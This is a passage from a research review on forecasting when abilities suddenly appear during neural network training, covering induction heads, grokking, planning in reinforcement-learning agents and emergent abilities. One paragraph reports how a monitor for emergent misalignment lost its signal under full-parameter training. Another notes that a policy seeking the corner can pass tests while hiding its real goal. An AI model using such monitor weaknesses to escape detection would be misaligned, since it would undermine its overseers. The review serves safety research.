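Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 with different batch sizes *B* (the number of text passages per training step) and context sizes *C* (the number of tokens per passage). To date the heads, they fitted three straight segments to each run's induction score, one each for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau, and took the first bend. Across 35 models, including six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters,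 the bend came after about

steps = e^13.26 × *B*^−0.37 × *C*^−0.62.

Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the number of steps by about 23 percent, and doubling the context size by about 35 percent. The number of parameters made no detectable difference. When the researchers fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained 77 to 93 percent of the variance, depending on which models they held out.

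The formula doesn't use the content of the text. In natural text, more repetition made the heads stronger but did not make them form earlier. In artificial text, whether the heads formed at all depended on repetition. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often an earlier token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it. Heads formed when 10 percent of tokens repeated an earlier token and 30 percent of those repeats were followed by the same token as before. They did not form when the two percentages were swapped, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs.

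A formula based on settings predicts the same formation step for every run with those settings, but real runs differ. In six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues trained with three random seeds each, the standard deviation of the formation step was roughly 2 to 16 percent. To tell whether a particular run is early or late, a developer has to measure something during the run.

### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

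Howe tried to predict these differences between seeds. The main experiment trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language in which each token influences the next and passages repeat at varying distances. If the distances were fixed, a model could copy by always looking back the same number of tokens, without an induction head. An early version of the language allowed this shortcut, which Howe caught in a trial run.

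Onset was the step at which the model's advantage on repeated sequences reached 2 nats and stayed there for two evaluations in a row. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a gain of 2 nats makes the correct token about 7.4 times as probable. The precursor was the previous-token head, the first-layer head whose output the induction head searches. A head's previous-token score measures how strongly it attends to the token just before, and the alarm went off when any first-layer head's score reached 0.10.

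*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the induction circuit into five computations, and Howe's alarm measures only the first, attention to the previous token. This gives a mechanical reason to expect the alarm early, but it also means the alarm might go off in a network that never completes the other four.

Another 15 networks were negative runs. Ten trained on the same language without any repetition, so training did not reward copying. The other five had only one layer, and Olsson and colleagues had reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads never form in one-layer models.

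In the 30 ordinary runs, onset came between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The latest onset was 1.31 times the earliest, barely above the minimum spread of 1.3 that Howe had required in advance. The alarm came before onset in every run, by 825 to 1,125 steps. The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15 percent of the time to onset. The order of the alarms closely matched the order of the onsets, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95 percent interval 0.911 to 0.995).

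The forecast improves on knowing the configuration alone, but modestly in absolute terms. Someone who had seen the earlier runs could guess step 6,525 every time and never be wrong by more than 875 steps, or about 15 percent. Howe used 15 of the runs to set an interval around the forecast. The interval was 300 steps wide and contained the onset in all of the other 15 runs.

### Why the loss curve ranked the runs but gave no warning

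The best alarm based on training loss matched the precursor's rank correlation with a median lead of only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off 25 steps after onset. This is possible because a rank correlation compares only the order of two lists. Adding or subtracting the same number of steps from every alarm leaves the order unchanged, as in these three invented runs, which use the median lead times:

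| Run | Precursor alarm | Loss alarm | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4,675 | 5,600 | 5,650 |
| Middle | 5,525 | 6,450 | 6,500 |
| Late | 6,425 | 7,350 | 7,400 |

Both alarms rank the runs perfectly in order of onset, but an alarm that always went off 500 steps after onset would do the same, so perfect ranking doesn't show that an alarm gives advance warning. The training loss falls sharply because the network is learning to copy, so an alarm triggered by that fall detects the change while it is happening.

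Howe had planned to compare the two alarms only by rank correlation, but reports that this was a mistake. The comparison favored the loss-based alarm in one way, because Howe chose its threshold after seeing the results. But Howe gives figures only for the best threshold. A higher threshold would have triggered the alarm earlier, but it is unclear how much less accurate the alarm would have been.

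In this language, the network's early behaviour did not help predict onset. Copying improved slightly before the main jump, but the timing of that improvement had almost no relation to the timing of onset (a correlation of −0.03).

### Tests on settings the rule had never seen

Because a rule can fit the runs that produced it and fail on others, Howe fixed the alarm threshold and the interval and recorded them publicly before training new networks. The first blind test used wider networks and less repetitive text, and all ten onsets fell inside their intervals. The second test used the original architecture with a new artificial language, and nine of ten onsets fell inside, as expected from a 90 percent interval. The median lead stayed close to 1,000 steps in both tests, and three new negative runs in each produced no false alarms.

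Howe had thought the fixed wait of about 975 steps was the part of the rule most likely to fail in these tests, and then looked for changes that would break it. Halving the learning rate multiplied the wait by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. With the lower learning rate, the original interval would have ended roughly 1,100 steps before a typical onset.

The ratio between the two times was much more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at 84.3 percent of the time to onset (the median), so

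onset ≈ 1.19 × alarm step.

The ratio ranged from 1.11 to 1.36, and Howe used this range as the new forecast window. For an alarm at step 5,000, the best guess is step 5,950 and the window runs from 5,550 to 6,800. In a third blind test, with another new learning rate, all five onsets fell inside their windows.

That window is 1,250 steps wide, more than four times as wide as the original interval and not much narrower than the full 1,750-step spread of the 30 seeds. For a configuration that has been run before, it adds little to the average of earlier runs. It is more useful when the developer has changed the speed of training and has no earlier runs to average. Five successes out of five are weak evidence that the window is reliable, since the true coverage could still be as low as 55 percent at 95 percent confidence. The five observed ratios lay between 1.16 and 1.23, though, so a narrower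 window might have worked too.

A constant ratio across learning rates would be expected if a lower learning rate slows all of training by the same factor, because every milestone would then stay at the same fraction of the way to onset. It is harder to explain why the fraction also stayed near 84 percent across languages and network widths. Howe suggests that other patterns in the data compete with copying for the optimiser's updates, but has not tested this. The fraction could well differ for another ability.

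### A language designed to cause false alarms

The first set of negative runs was an easier test than Howe had intended, because previous-token heads did not form. The plan assumed that they would form even in text without repetition, which would have tested whether the alarm could distinguish a precursor from the finished ability. But the previous-token score never rose above 0.061. Each token in that language depended only on the one before it, so the network could predict it without attending to anything earlier. The runs therefore show that the alarm stays silent when neither the precursor nor the ability forms.

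For a harder test, Howe made a "trap" language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats. Two earlier attempts had failed. In one, the added pattern was too hard to learn, so nothing pushed the heads to form. In the other, the model had so much else to learn that it did not develop copying in the time allowed.

In the final version, ten networks that could not learn to copy still formed previous-token heads, and the alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400. The same weakness appeared with the taxi networks trained on shortest routes, which developed a good sense of direction but never a reliable map. A component that one ability requires may also be useful for something else, in which case its appearance is weak evidence that the ability is coming.

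Howe had also specified in advance a combined alarm that requires both the previous-token score and an early improvement in copying at the same evaluation. The improvement alone was unreliable, since it briefly set off an alarm in two of the ten trap-language runs that did learn to copy. The combined alarm went off in none of the ten blocked runs. In the ten that learned to copy, it went off a median of 1,900 steps before onset, and the order of the alarms matched the order of the onsets.

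It is unclear which half of the combined alarm supplied the timing. If the previous-token heads formed as early in the successful runs as in the blocked ones, the timing came mostly from the early improvement in copying, which had carried no information about timing in the first language. A developer might therefore need to recheck the combined alarm for each new kind of data, even if both parts are well understood.

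Howe reports that the correctly chosen alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. Even if the 33 runs are treated as one sample, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 9 percent at 95 percent confidence. But the runs come from several experiments and do not all test the same rule. Only ten used the trap language, and with ten runs the false-alarm rate could be as high as 26 percent at the same confidence. A developer should probably give the 26 percent figure more weight, because useful components in a real language model are likely to serve several purposes.

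### Public models of larger size

All the networks in these forecasting experiments had one or two layers. For larger models, Howe measured the same quantities at public checkpoints of five Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. At 1.07 billion tokens, the models could barely copy, but the previous-token score had already reached 0.37. At the next checkpoint, the advantage from copying was 9.7 nats. The previous-token score also rose before copying in two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the first generation, the score was 0.43 at 8 billion tokens, and copying passed the threshold by 12 billion. In the second, the score was 0.22 at 1 billion tokens, when copying was still absent, but the next checkpoint was at 21 billion.

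These results support the order of events, but the checkpoints are too far apart to confirm the 1.19 ratio. Howe reports leads of one to eight checkpoints in Pythia, whose early checkpoints come at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, followed by step 1,000. If the lead of eight refers to neighbouring public checkpoints, that alarm came within the first few steps of training, whereas a ratio of 1.19 would put it 84 percent of the way to onset.

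All five Pythia models began to copy between the same two checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000. Howe takes this as support for the idea that the configuration determines when copying begins. The support is weak because the gap between the checkpoints is wide enough to hide a spread in onset like the one between the 30 small networks.

Howe also says that public suites can't be used to test forecasts for individual seeds because they contain only one run per configuration. That is no longer quite true, since *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The new runs follow the original checkpoint schedule, however, so there are still no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

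Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used these runs to measure when each model learned to complete one particular repeated sequence. The timing varied between seeds of the same model size, and some of the smaller models never learned it during training. All ten seeds learned it at both 160 and 410 million parameters. The small models that failed could serve as natural negative runs, although a model that fails on a single prompt may still have induction heads.

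Baherwani and colleagues also found causal evidence that attention is the bottleneck. They took the last checkpoint before a model could do the task and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. This gave the earlier model most of the later one's performance. For the repeated sequence, the important patterns included attention to the previous token and copying. Both formed between the same two checkpoints, so the experiment doesn't show that either one can be used to predict the transition in advance.

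Whether previous-token heads appear before induction heads can depend on how one counts them. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active parameters each. In OLMo, three strong induction heads were present by 23 billion tokens, but 30 previous-token heads were not present until 117 billion. This doesn't contradict Howe, since one previous-token head can be enough for the circuit. But an alarm set to go off at 30 previous-token heads would have come long after the induction heads formed.

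A monitor also shouldn't follow a fixed list of heads. Xu compared the first induction heads to form with those present at the end of training, and found that only about a third of the heads in either group were in both. In OLMoE, a related model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the two strongest early heads had lost nearly all their induction behaviour by the end. Howe's alarm avoids this problem by taking the highest score in the layer at each evaluation.

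Xu proposes an earlier signal, the number of independent directions in a head's output. In Pythia's strongest final induction head, this number jumped from about 3 to 27 by 0.54 billion tokens, while the induction score passed its threshold by 6.3 billion. Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead. But the last checkpoint examined before 6.3 billion tokens was at 1.07 billion, so the head may have formed soon after 1.07 billion, and the real lead could be closer to twofold. The signal also rises in heads that develop other functions, so it is not specific to induction.

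No other group appears to have repeated Howe's forecasts or published a critique of them. Cost should not prevent a replication, since Howe lists a single consumer graphics card as the hardware for the whole project. An independent test would be valuable partly because Howe recorded the predictions in the project's own public repository instead of with an outside registry.

### When the training recipe changes

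Howe developed the scoring method on 466 networks trained on modular arithmetic or handwritten digits, tasks on which networks can grok. Many of these runs came from experiments that changed the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) describes a set of these runs in which the network was trained to add two numbers modulo 97. An extra training objective pulled together the internal vectors of chosen groups of examples, and whether the network grokked depended largely on which groups were chosen.

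| What the experiment imposed | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 of 10 |
| Groups with the same sum | 22 of 30 |
| Groups with the same difference | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| No groups, but the weight norm of the same-sum runs | 0 of 15 |

Grouping by difference is wrong for addition, but it needs the same periodic features, which may be why it did so little harm. The last row is a problem for any alarm based on the weight norm. The same-sum networks often generalised with norms two to three times the usual size, while networks forced to follow the same norms without the groups never generalised. The same norm could therefore come from a network about to grok or from one that was stuck.

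An alarm that combined several signals did very well on new seeds when the training recipe stayed the same. Its median lead was 10,400 steps, about 60 percent of the delay before grokking, and it gave no false alarms in runs that had settled into the wrong structure. Howe then fitted the alarms only on ordinary runs of the handwritten-digit task and tested them on runs with an altered recipe. The weight norm's median lead fell to zero, and the combined alarm also failed. The combined alarm relied on conditions such as the weight norm to avoid false alarms, and the new recipe changed those conditions.

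A simpler alarm, based only on the structure of the internal representation, still gave up to 16,400 steps of warning after the change. But it was prone to false alarms in networks that had formed the right structure and still failed to generalise. In the modular-arithmetic runs, such networks often showed more apparent progress than successful ones before grokking, and Howe found no alarm that kept the false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent. Thresholds fitted to either the arithmetic or the digits task did not work on the other.

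Howe got the best compromise by letting the simpler alarm go off only while the weight norm was in a range where earlier experiments had shown that grokking was possible. Because this range came from knowledge of the mechanism rather than a fit to the ordinary runs, the alarm still gave 12,400 steps of warning under the new recipe and missed no onsets. This result is encouraging, but it required a good deal of prior research on exactly this kind of network.

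Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, encountered a similar problem when monitoring larger language models for broadly harmful behaviour that can develop when further training on a narrow task goes wrong. On new datasets, their monitor flagged 2.0 percent of safe checkpoints and missed 1.8 percent of dangerous ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm at or before the point where the behaviour crossed their threshold. The researchers had trained only a small set of added parameters in these models. When they trained all parameters instead, the overall shift in the activations levelled off within ten steps, so its size no longer showed how far the harmful change had gone.

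A developer who doesn't know of any precursor needs a signal that works without knowledge of the task. Howe tested one in the grokking networks, a label-free measure of the activation spectrum. At first it gave a lead of 34,200 steps, the longest in the study. But in a preplanned confirmation test, it produced false alarms in new networks that had learned the wrong structure. Howe examined individual runs and found that the measure had mostly detected the experimental changes to training, not the approach of grokking.

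## World models and planning in reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training data, unlike most of the networks discussed so far, which learned from data that someone else had collected. The agent acts and receives rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. As the policy improves, the agent reaches new situations, so its training data changes too.

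This makes onsets harder to interpret, because reward can jump without any new structure forming inside the network. Suppose an agent faces the same choice in every episode and picks the rewarded action with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)), where *θ* is its only parameter. A standard policy-gradient update changes *θ* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), so on average

d*p*/d*t* = *p*²(1 − *p*)².

While *p* is small, the agent rarely finds the reward and learns almost nothing. *p* takes about 95 units of training time to rise from 1 percent to 10 percent, then only 13 more to reach 50 percent. The agent has only one parameter, so it could not have formed a world model, and the jump comes from exploration alone.

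The changing data also affect the measurements. A probe's score may rise because the agent has begun to visit situations that are easier to decode, even if its representation has not improved.

The agents in the next three experiments are "model-free", which means that their designers did not give them a simulator to plan with.

### A map in the memory of a blind agent

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to walk to a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agents had no camera. At each step, an agent received its goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to its start. It could then move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. It started each episode with an empty memory, a list of numbers that it updated at every step. It earned reward for approaching and reaching the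 goal.

The agent reached its goal 95.1 percent of the time in houses it had never visited. Its path efficiency, a score that compares its routes with the shortest ones and counts failures as zero, was 62.9 percent. A hand-written wall-following rule scored 46 percent on this measure, even with an oracle to tell it whether to go left or right at each wall. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of walking.

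To find out what the memory contained, the researchers copied it from the first agent, once that agent had reached its goal, into a second agent trained to use such memories. They then gave the second agent the same trip. It skipped the first agent's detours and scored 85.0 percent, and it did equally well on the return trip. When the second agent started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network led along the same path, it scored 13 points lower, at about 72 percent. The copied memory therefore accounts for 13 of the 22 points of improvement over the first agent. The other 9 points must have another source, perhaps the second agent's own training.

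The researchers also trained a separate network, called a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the memory. The overlap between the drawn and true plans averaged 32.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent when the decoder used an untrained agent's memory. This is weaker evidence than the transplant that the memory contains a map, because the decoder can fill in details from what houses usually look like. For example, when the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

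The main experiments compare trained agents with untrained ones, so they don't show when the map formed during training or whether it formed suddenly. An agent trained in a single house, with fixed coordinates, memorised its routes and succeeded every time there but never in a new house. It could serve as a negative control in tests for the map's onset, because its reward rises without a general ability to map. Wijmans and colleagues also found no conclusive evidence of a decodable map in agents with a depth camera, although such agents can navigate more efficiently than blind ones. A detector that relies on decoding a map might therefore miss the better navigators.

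### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) present the best evidence of planning in a model-free agent. They also followed the agent through part of its training. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. It cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

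The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid. It updates all these numbers three times before each move. Earlier researchers found that agents of this design solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first, which suggests that they use the extra computation to plan.

Bush and colleagues probed for the agent's future moves, because a probe for the current board would show little when the agent already receives the board as input. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe can also predict that this will never happen, and each uses only the 32 numbers for its own square.

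The probes were scored with F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls with both missed cases and wrong guesses. For the agent's own steps, the third-layer probe scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on the four directions. A probe that read the same square of the raw board scored zero on three of them and 0.23 on the fourth. A single square is a weak baseline, but the network probe still scored higher when both probes could also read the eight neighbouring squares. For "up", the network probe then scored 0.87 and the board probe 0.33.

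Across the whole grid, the predictions form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and the agent often drops routes that would not work. In one test, the obvious first push sealed off a corridor that the agent needed to enter. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three steps of waiting to do so when it was 14 squares long. This is consistent with a search that works backward from the far end.

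To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They then edited the numbers *g* for selected squares:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ,

where *w*ₖ is the probe's vector for answer *k*. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

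| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path | Same, random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits work very well for the agent's own path but less reliably for the boxes, especially in the first layer. The edits change behaviour over a whole level, not just the next move, so the representation functions as a plan.

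Bush and colleagues examined a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training moves. At each checkpoint, they fitted new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved if it first stood still for five steps. The probes could read the agent's plans from early in training, and waiting began to help in the same period. Across checkpoints, the probes' accuracy was strongly correlated with the number of extra levels solved. The researchers infer that the agent benefits reliably from waiting only once its plan representations are well enough formed.

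That order would suit an early warning, but they did not set an onset for either measure or report a lead time, and these checkpoints come from one agent. The probe scores are also hard to compare over time, because the correct answers depend on what the agent does next. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, so its future moves can't be predicted reliably and a probe would score badly whatever the agent represented. The score could then rise just because behaviour became more regular. The highest achievable score, which Garg calls the ceiling, changes during training, and fitting a new probe at each checkpoint doesn't correct for that. Repeating the edits at each checkpoint would better show when the plan first appears.

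### Regret and the local learning coefficient

A measure that needs no probe would avoid this difficulty. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, January 2026, revised November) extends the local learning coefficient (LLC) from loss to reward. The LLC measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around a network's parameters.

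In place of loss they use regret, the gap between the best achievable average return and the agent's own:

*G*(*w*) = *R*_max − *R*(*w*).

The return is the total reward in an episode, with later rewards discounted. In the experiment, an agent that reaches its goal after *T* moves has a return of *γ*^(*T*−1). With *γ* = 0.98, that is 0.83 after 10 moves and 0.68 after 20, so shorter paths have higher returns.

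A theorem extends the free energy formula for Bayesian learning to policies. The formula becomes *nG* + *λ* log *n*, where *n* is the number of episodes, *G* is the policy's regret, which replaces loss, and *λ* measures the policy's complexity. Because the regret term grows faster with *n* than the complexity term, a Bayesian learner may prefer a simple policy with high regret at first and switch abruptly to a more complex one with lower regret.

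Because the data change with the policy, the proof reweights each episode by how likely the candidate policy was to produce it, relative to the policy that did. It also assumes that no episode can beat the best expected return from its starting position, which holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. For policies stuck at a suboptimal local minimum, which an agent would occupy between transitions, the theorem requires a further condition that must be checked case by case. Like the original formula, the theorem does not describe ordinary training, so Elliott and colleagues treat it as a source of predictions to test.

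They tested it with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In 40 percent of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was equally likely to be anywhere. Only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese are possible, so they could calculate regret exactly. With these settings they trained 25 networks that differed only in their random seed, and in 23 the policy went through all three of the following phases.

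| Phase | What the mouse does | Average LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, whatever the board looks like | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Heads for the cheese wherever it is | 329 | 85 |

Regret stayed roughly level within a phase and dropped quickly between phases, while the LLC rose quickly at the same points. Elliott and colleagues call the two curves "opposing staircases". The norm of the weights rose steadily from about 70 to 77, without steps. In phase 3 the LLC gradually fell again although the policy hardly changed, which suggests that the network's representation of the same behaviour was becoming simpler.

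The researchers do not report the LLC changing before regret in any of the 25 runs. The LLC rose with each transition, so in this experiment it can be used to detect a change but not to forecast one. It also took a lot of computation, since each estimate used 144 million simulated levels (five sampling chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 levels per step).

The researchers also estimated the LLC using only levels with the cheese in the corner. Mice in phases 2 and 3 both behave perfectly on those levels, so regret is zero before and after the transition and cannot reveal it. Yet the LLC estimate often spiked or changed slope when the mouse learned to find cheese elsewhere. This matters for safety because a phase 2 mouse tested only on those levels would appear to seek cheese when it actually seeks the corner. A developer might use the LLC to detect such a hidden change without knowing which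 situations to test. But these estimates were much noisier, both within and between runs, and the researchers give no count of how often the signal appeared or how often it appeared without a transition.

The training settings predicted the timing better than any measurement taken during the run. Across runs with different settings, the number of training steps between the start of phase 1 and the start of phase 2 was close to

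−180.2 + 687.9*α* + 15.1/(1 − *γ*),

where *α* is the share of episodes in which the cheese could be anywhere. The formula explained 99.3 percent of the variance, and its worst error was about 9 percent. It comes from the same runs it describes, so its accuracy on new settings is unknown. But an LLC alarm would have to improve on it to be worth the cost, much as a signal for induction heads has to improve on a formula based on batch and context size.

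### New representations or new uses for old ones

Agents like the mouse start from random parameters and learn everything from reward, whereas a language model has already learned from a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The model might build new internal representations during this training, or it might learn to use ones it already has.

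Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, favour the second view. They picture reasoning as a walk through a network of intermediate states. A pretrained model has many possible next steps at each state, and reinforcement learning prunes them until only a few reliable paths remain. Training on one problem helps with others that need the same next step. If two problems need different next steps from the same state, they compete, and the model may lose the ability to solve one of them.

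As this account predicts, accuracy on some individual problems rose and then fell while a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was being trained, even though the average reward kept rising, quickly at first and then slowly. Because the average can hide such changes, a developer who cares about one dangerous task would need to track that task separately. However, the evidence is limited to the shapes of the curves for particular problems and doesn't include a measured onset for each.

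The average reward curve can't show whether the model's reasoning paths existed before reinforcement learning, because similar curves appear with or without earlier knowledge. Hu and colleagues found the same two-stage curve in a transformer with 14,000 parameters that learned a sliding puzzle from random weights, and in a table of transition probabilities with no neural network.

Their more useful result for a developer is about when to briefly interrupt reinforcement learning and train the language model directly on its own correct solutions. Doing this at the bend between the fast and slow stages produced a final model that solved more problems, especially when it could make many attempts at each. When they did it at step 400, well into the slow stage, the reward fell sharply and later recovered only to its previous level. The bend is visible in ordinary training curves, but only after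 the fact, as the point where reward growth slows and answers start getting longer instead of shorter.

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) looked directly for new representations. They used GRPO to train three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe, and saved a checkpoint every 300 steps. The trained models chose the best move in 27 to 76 percent of positions, depending on the model and set-up. The original models did so in 0.4 to 8 percent, even when forced to use the required answer format.

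The probes' scores hardly changed with training. Nagar and Tan scored each probe by how often it ranked a positive example above a negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the middle layer of the best model, probes for whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the board was legal all scored 1.000 before and after training. Probes for harder concepts, including the strategic situation (such as whether the player must block) and the board's symmetry, scored between 0.68 and 0.87, and none changed by more than 0.005.

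The prominence of each concept did change. The researchers used t-SNE to project the model's activations for all 5,478 legal positions onto two dimensions, then measured how clearly each concept separated them along the main axis. In layer 12, the statistic for whose turn it was fell from 5,285 to 316, while the one for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330. The exact sizes deserve little weight because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods rather than distances, and its axes have no fixed meaning.

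This reorganisation also seems to have had little effect on the choice of move. The researchers took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board's run into the other's. At layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying activations at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. A detector based on the large change in layer 12 would have tracked something the final decision apparently did not depend on.

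Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning neither added nor removed information about the concepts. Their evidence supports this well for the concepts they probed, but the experiment could have missed others. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would not have seen a representation that formed while it worked through the position. The model also has little need to build a new world model for tic-tac-toe, because the prompt already describes the whole board. A game with a hidden state would be a harder test.

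Still, the result shows a limit of using probes to warn that a behaviour is about to appear. If a representation is already present when reinforcement learning starts, a probe for it gives the same reading at every checkpoint. A developer would instead have to measure when the model starts to use the representation, for example by repeating the swaps at every checkpoint and finding when they begin to change the move. The choice of moves improved only gradually in this study, so a task with a sharper onset would be more informative.

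Probing a model before reinforcement learning may help predict how much it will improve. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes. They varied how much each network practised predicting the colours on the cube after a series of moves, then gave all the networks the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with GRPO. Across 41 networks for each size of cube, those with more accurate probes of the cube's state before GRPO tended to gain more from it. The correlation was 0.80 for the 2×2×2 cube and 0.35 for the 3×3×3 cube. It rose to 0.94 and 0.84 when the researchers left out the seven networks with the least accurate probes, some of which hardly ever found a solution for GRPO to reward.

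Excluding those networks makes the relationship look more dependable than it would be for a developer, who might not know beforehand that a model belongs in the excluded group. The probe may also be unnecessary. On the larger cube, its accuracy correlated at 0.96 with the share of puzzles the networks solved before GRPO and at 0.98 with the share they solved afterwards, so an ordinary test before GRPO might have predicted the final score almost as well.

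## Sudden benchmark gains as models grow

Most of the jumps discussed so far happened while a single network was training. Researchers also see jumps when they compare finished models of different sizes. In these cases, developers want to know whether they can predict a larger model's behavior from tests on smaller ones.

### Abilities that small models lacked

The best-known claim about these jumps comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022). It defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10²² training operations (13 billion parameters), and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³ (68 billion). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in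 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

A model's failure at a task can be wrongly blamed on its architecture. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the architecture was the cause. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, succeeded without a major change of architecture.

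Wei and colleagues called these jumps phase transitions, but they also noticed that on six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores were flat.

### Ten correct tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned that complication into an objection. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the scoring gives credit only if all *L* tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the score is about

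*p*ᴸ.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but most of the gain in exact-match score comes at the end. A small test set also makes the jump look sharper. With 100 questions, a model whose true score is 0.001 will score zero about nine times in ten and appear unable to do the task at all.

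Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden gains depend on how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives a typical example, in which accuracy on one benchmark was 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. If the answers had four tokens, those scores would correspond to per-token accuracies of about 32, 53 and 95 percent, a much less dramatic rise. The parameter count also grew thirteenfold between the last two points, so these three points can't show how steep the rise was.

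Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of the jumps Wei had listed there appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests use those two metrics. The more direct evidence is that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which accounts for the probability a model gives to each option. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the reported jumps came from the choice of metric, but they did not rule out real ones.

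### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Some jumps remain after the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tracked language models' scores on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, over the course of training. Accuracy stayed at chance until the pretraining loss (the average loss on ordinary training text) fell to about 2.2. The probability the models assigned to the correct option began to rise at the same point, although that measure has no built-in threshold.

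The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues explain why this need not mean progress. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random one has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score by becoming less overconfident, without getting better at picking the right answer, and some of LaMDA's smooth improvement could have come from this.

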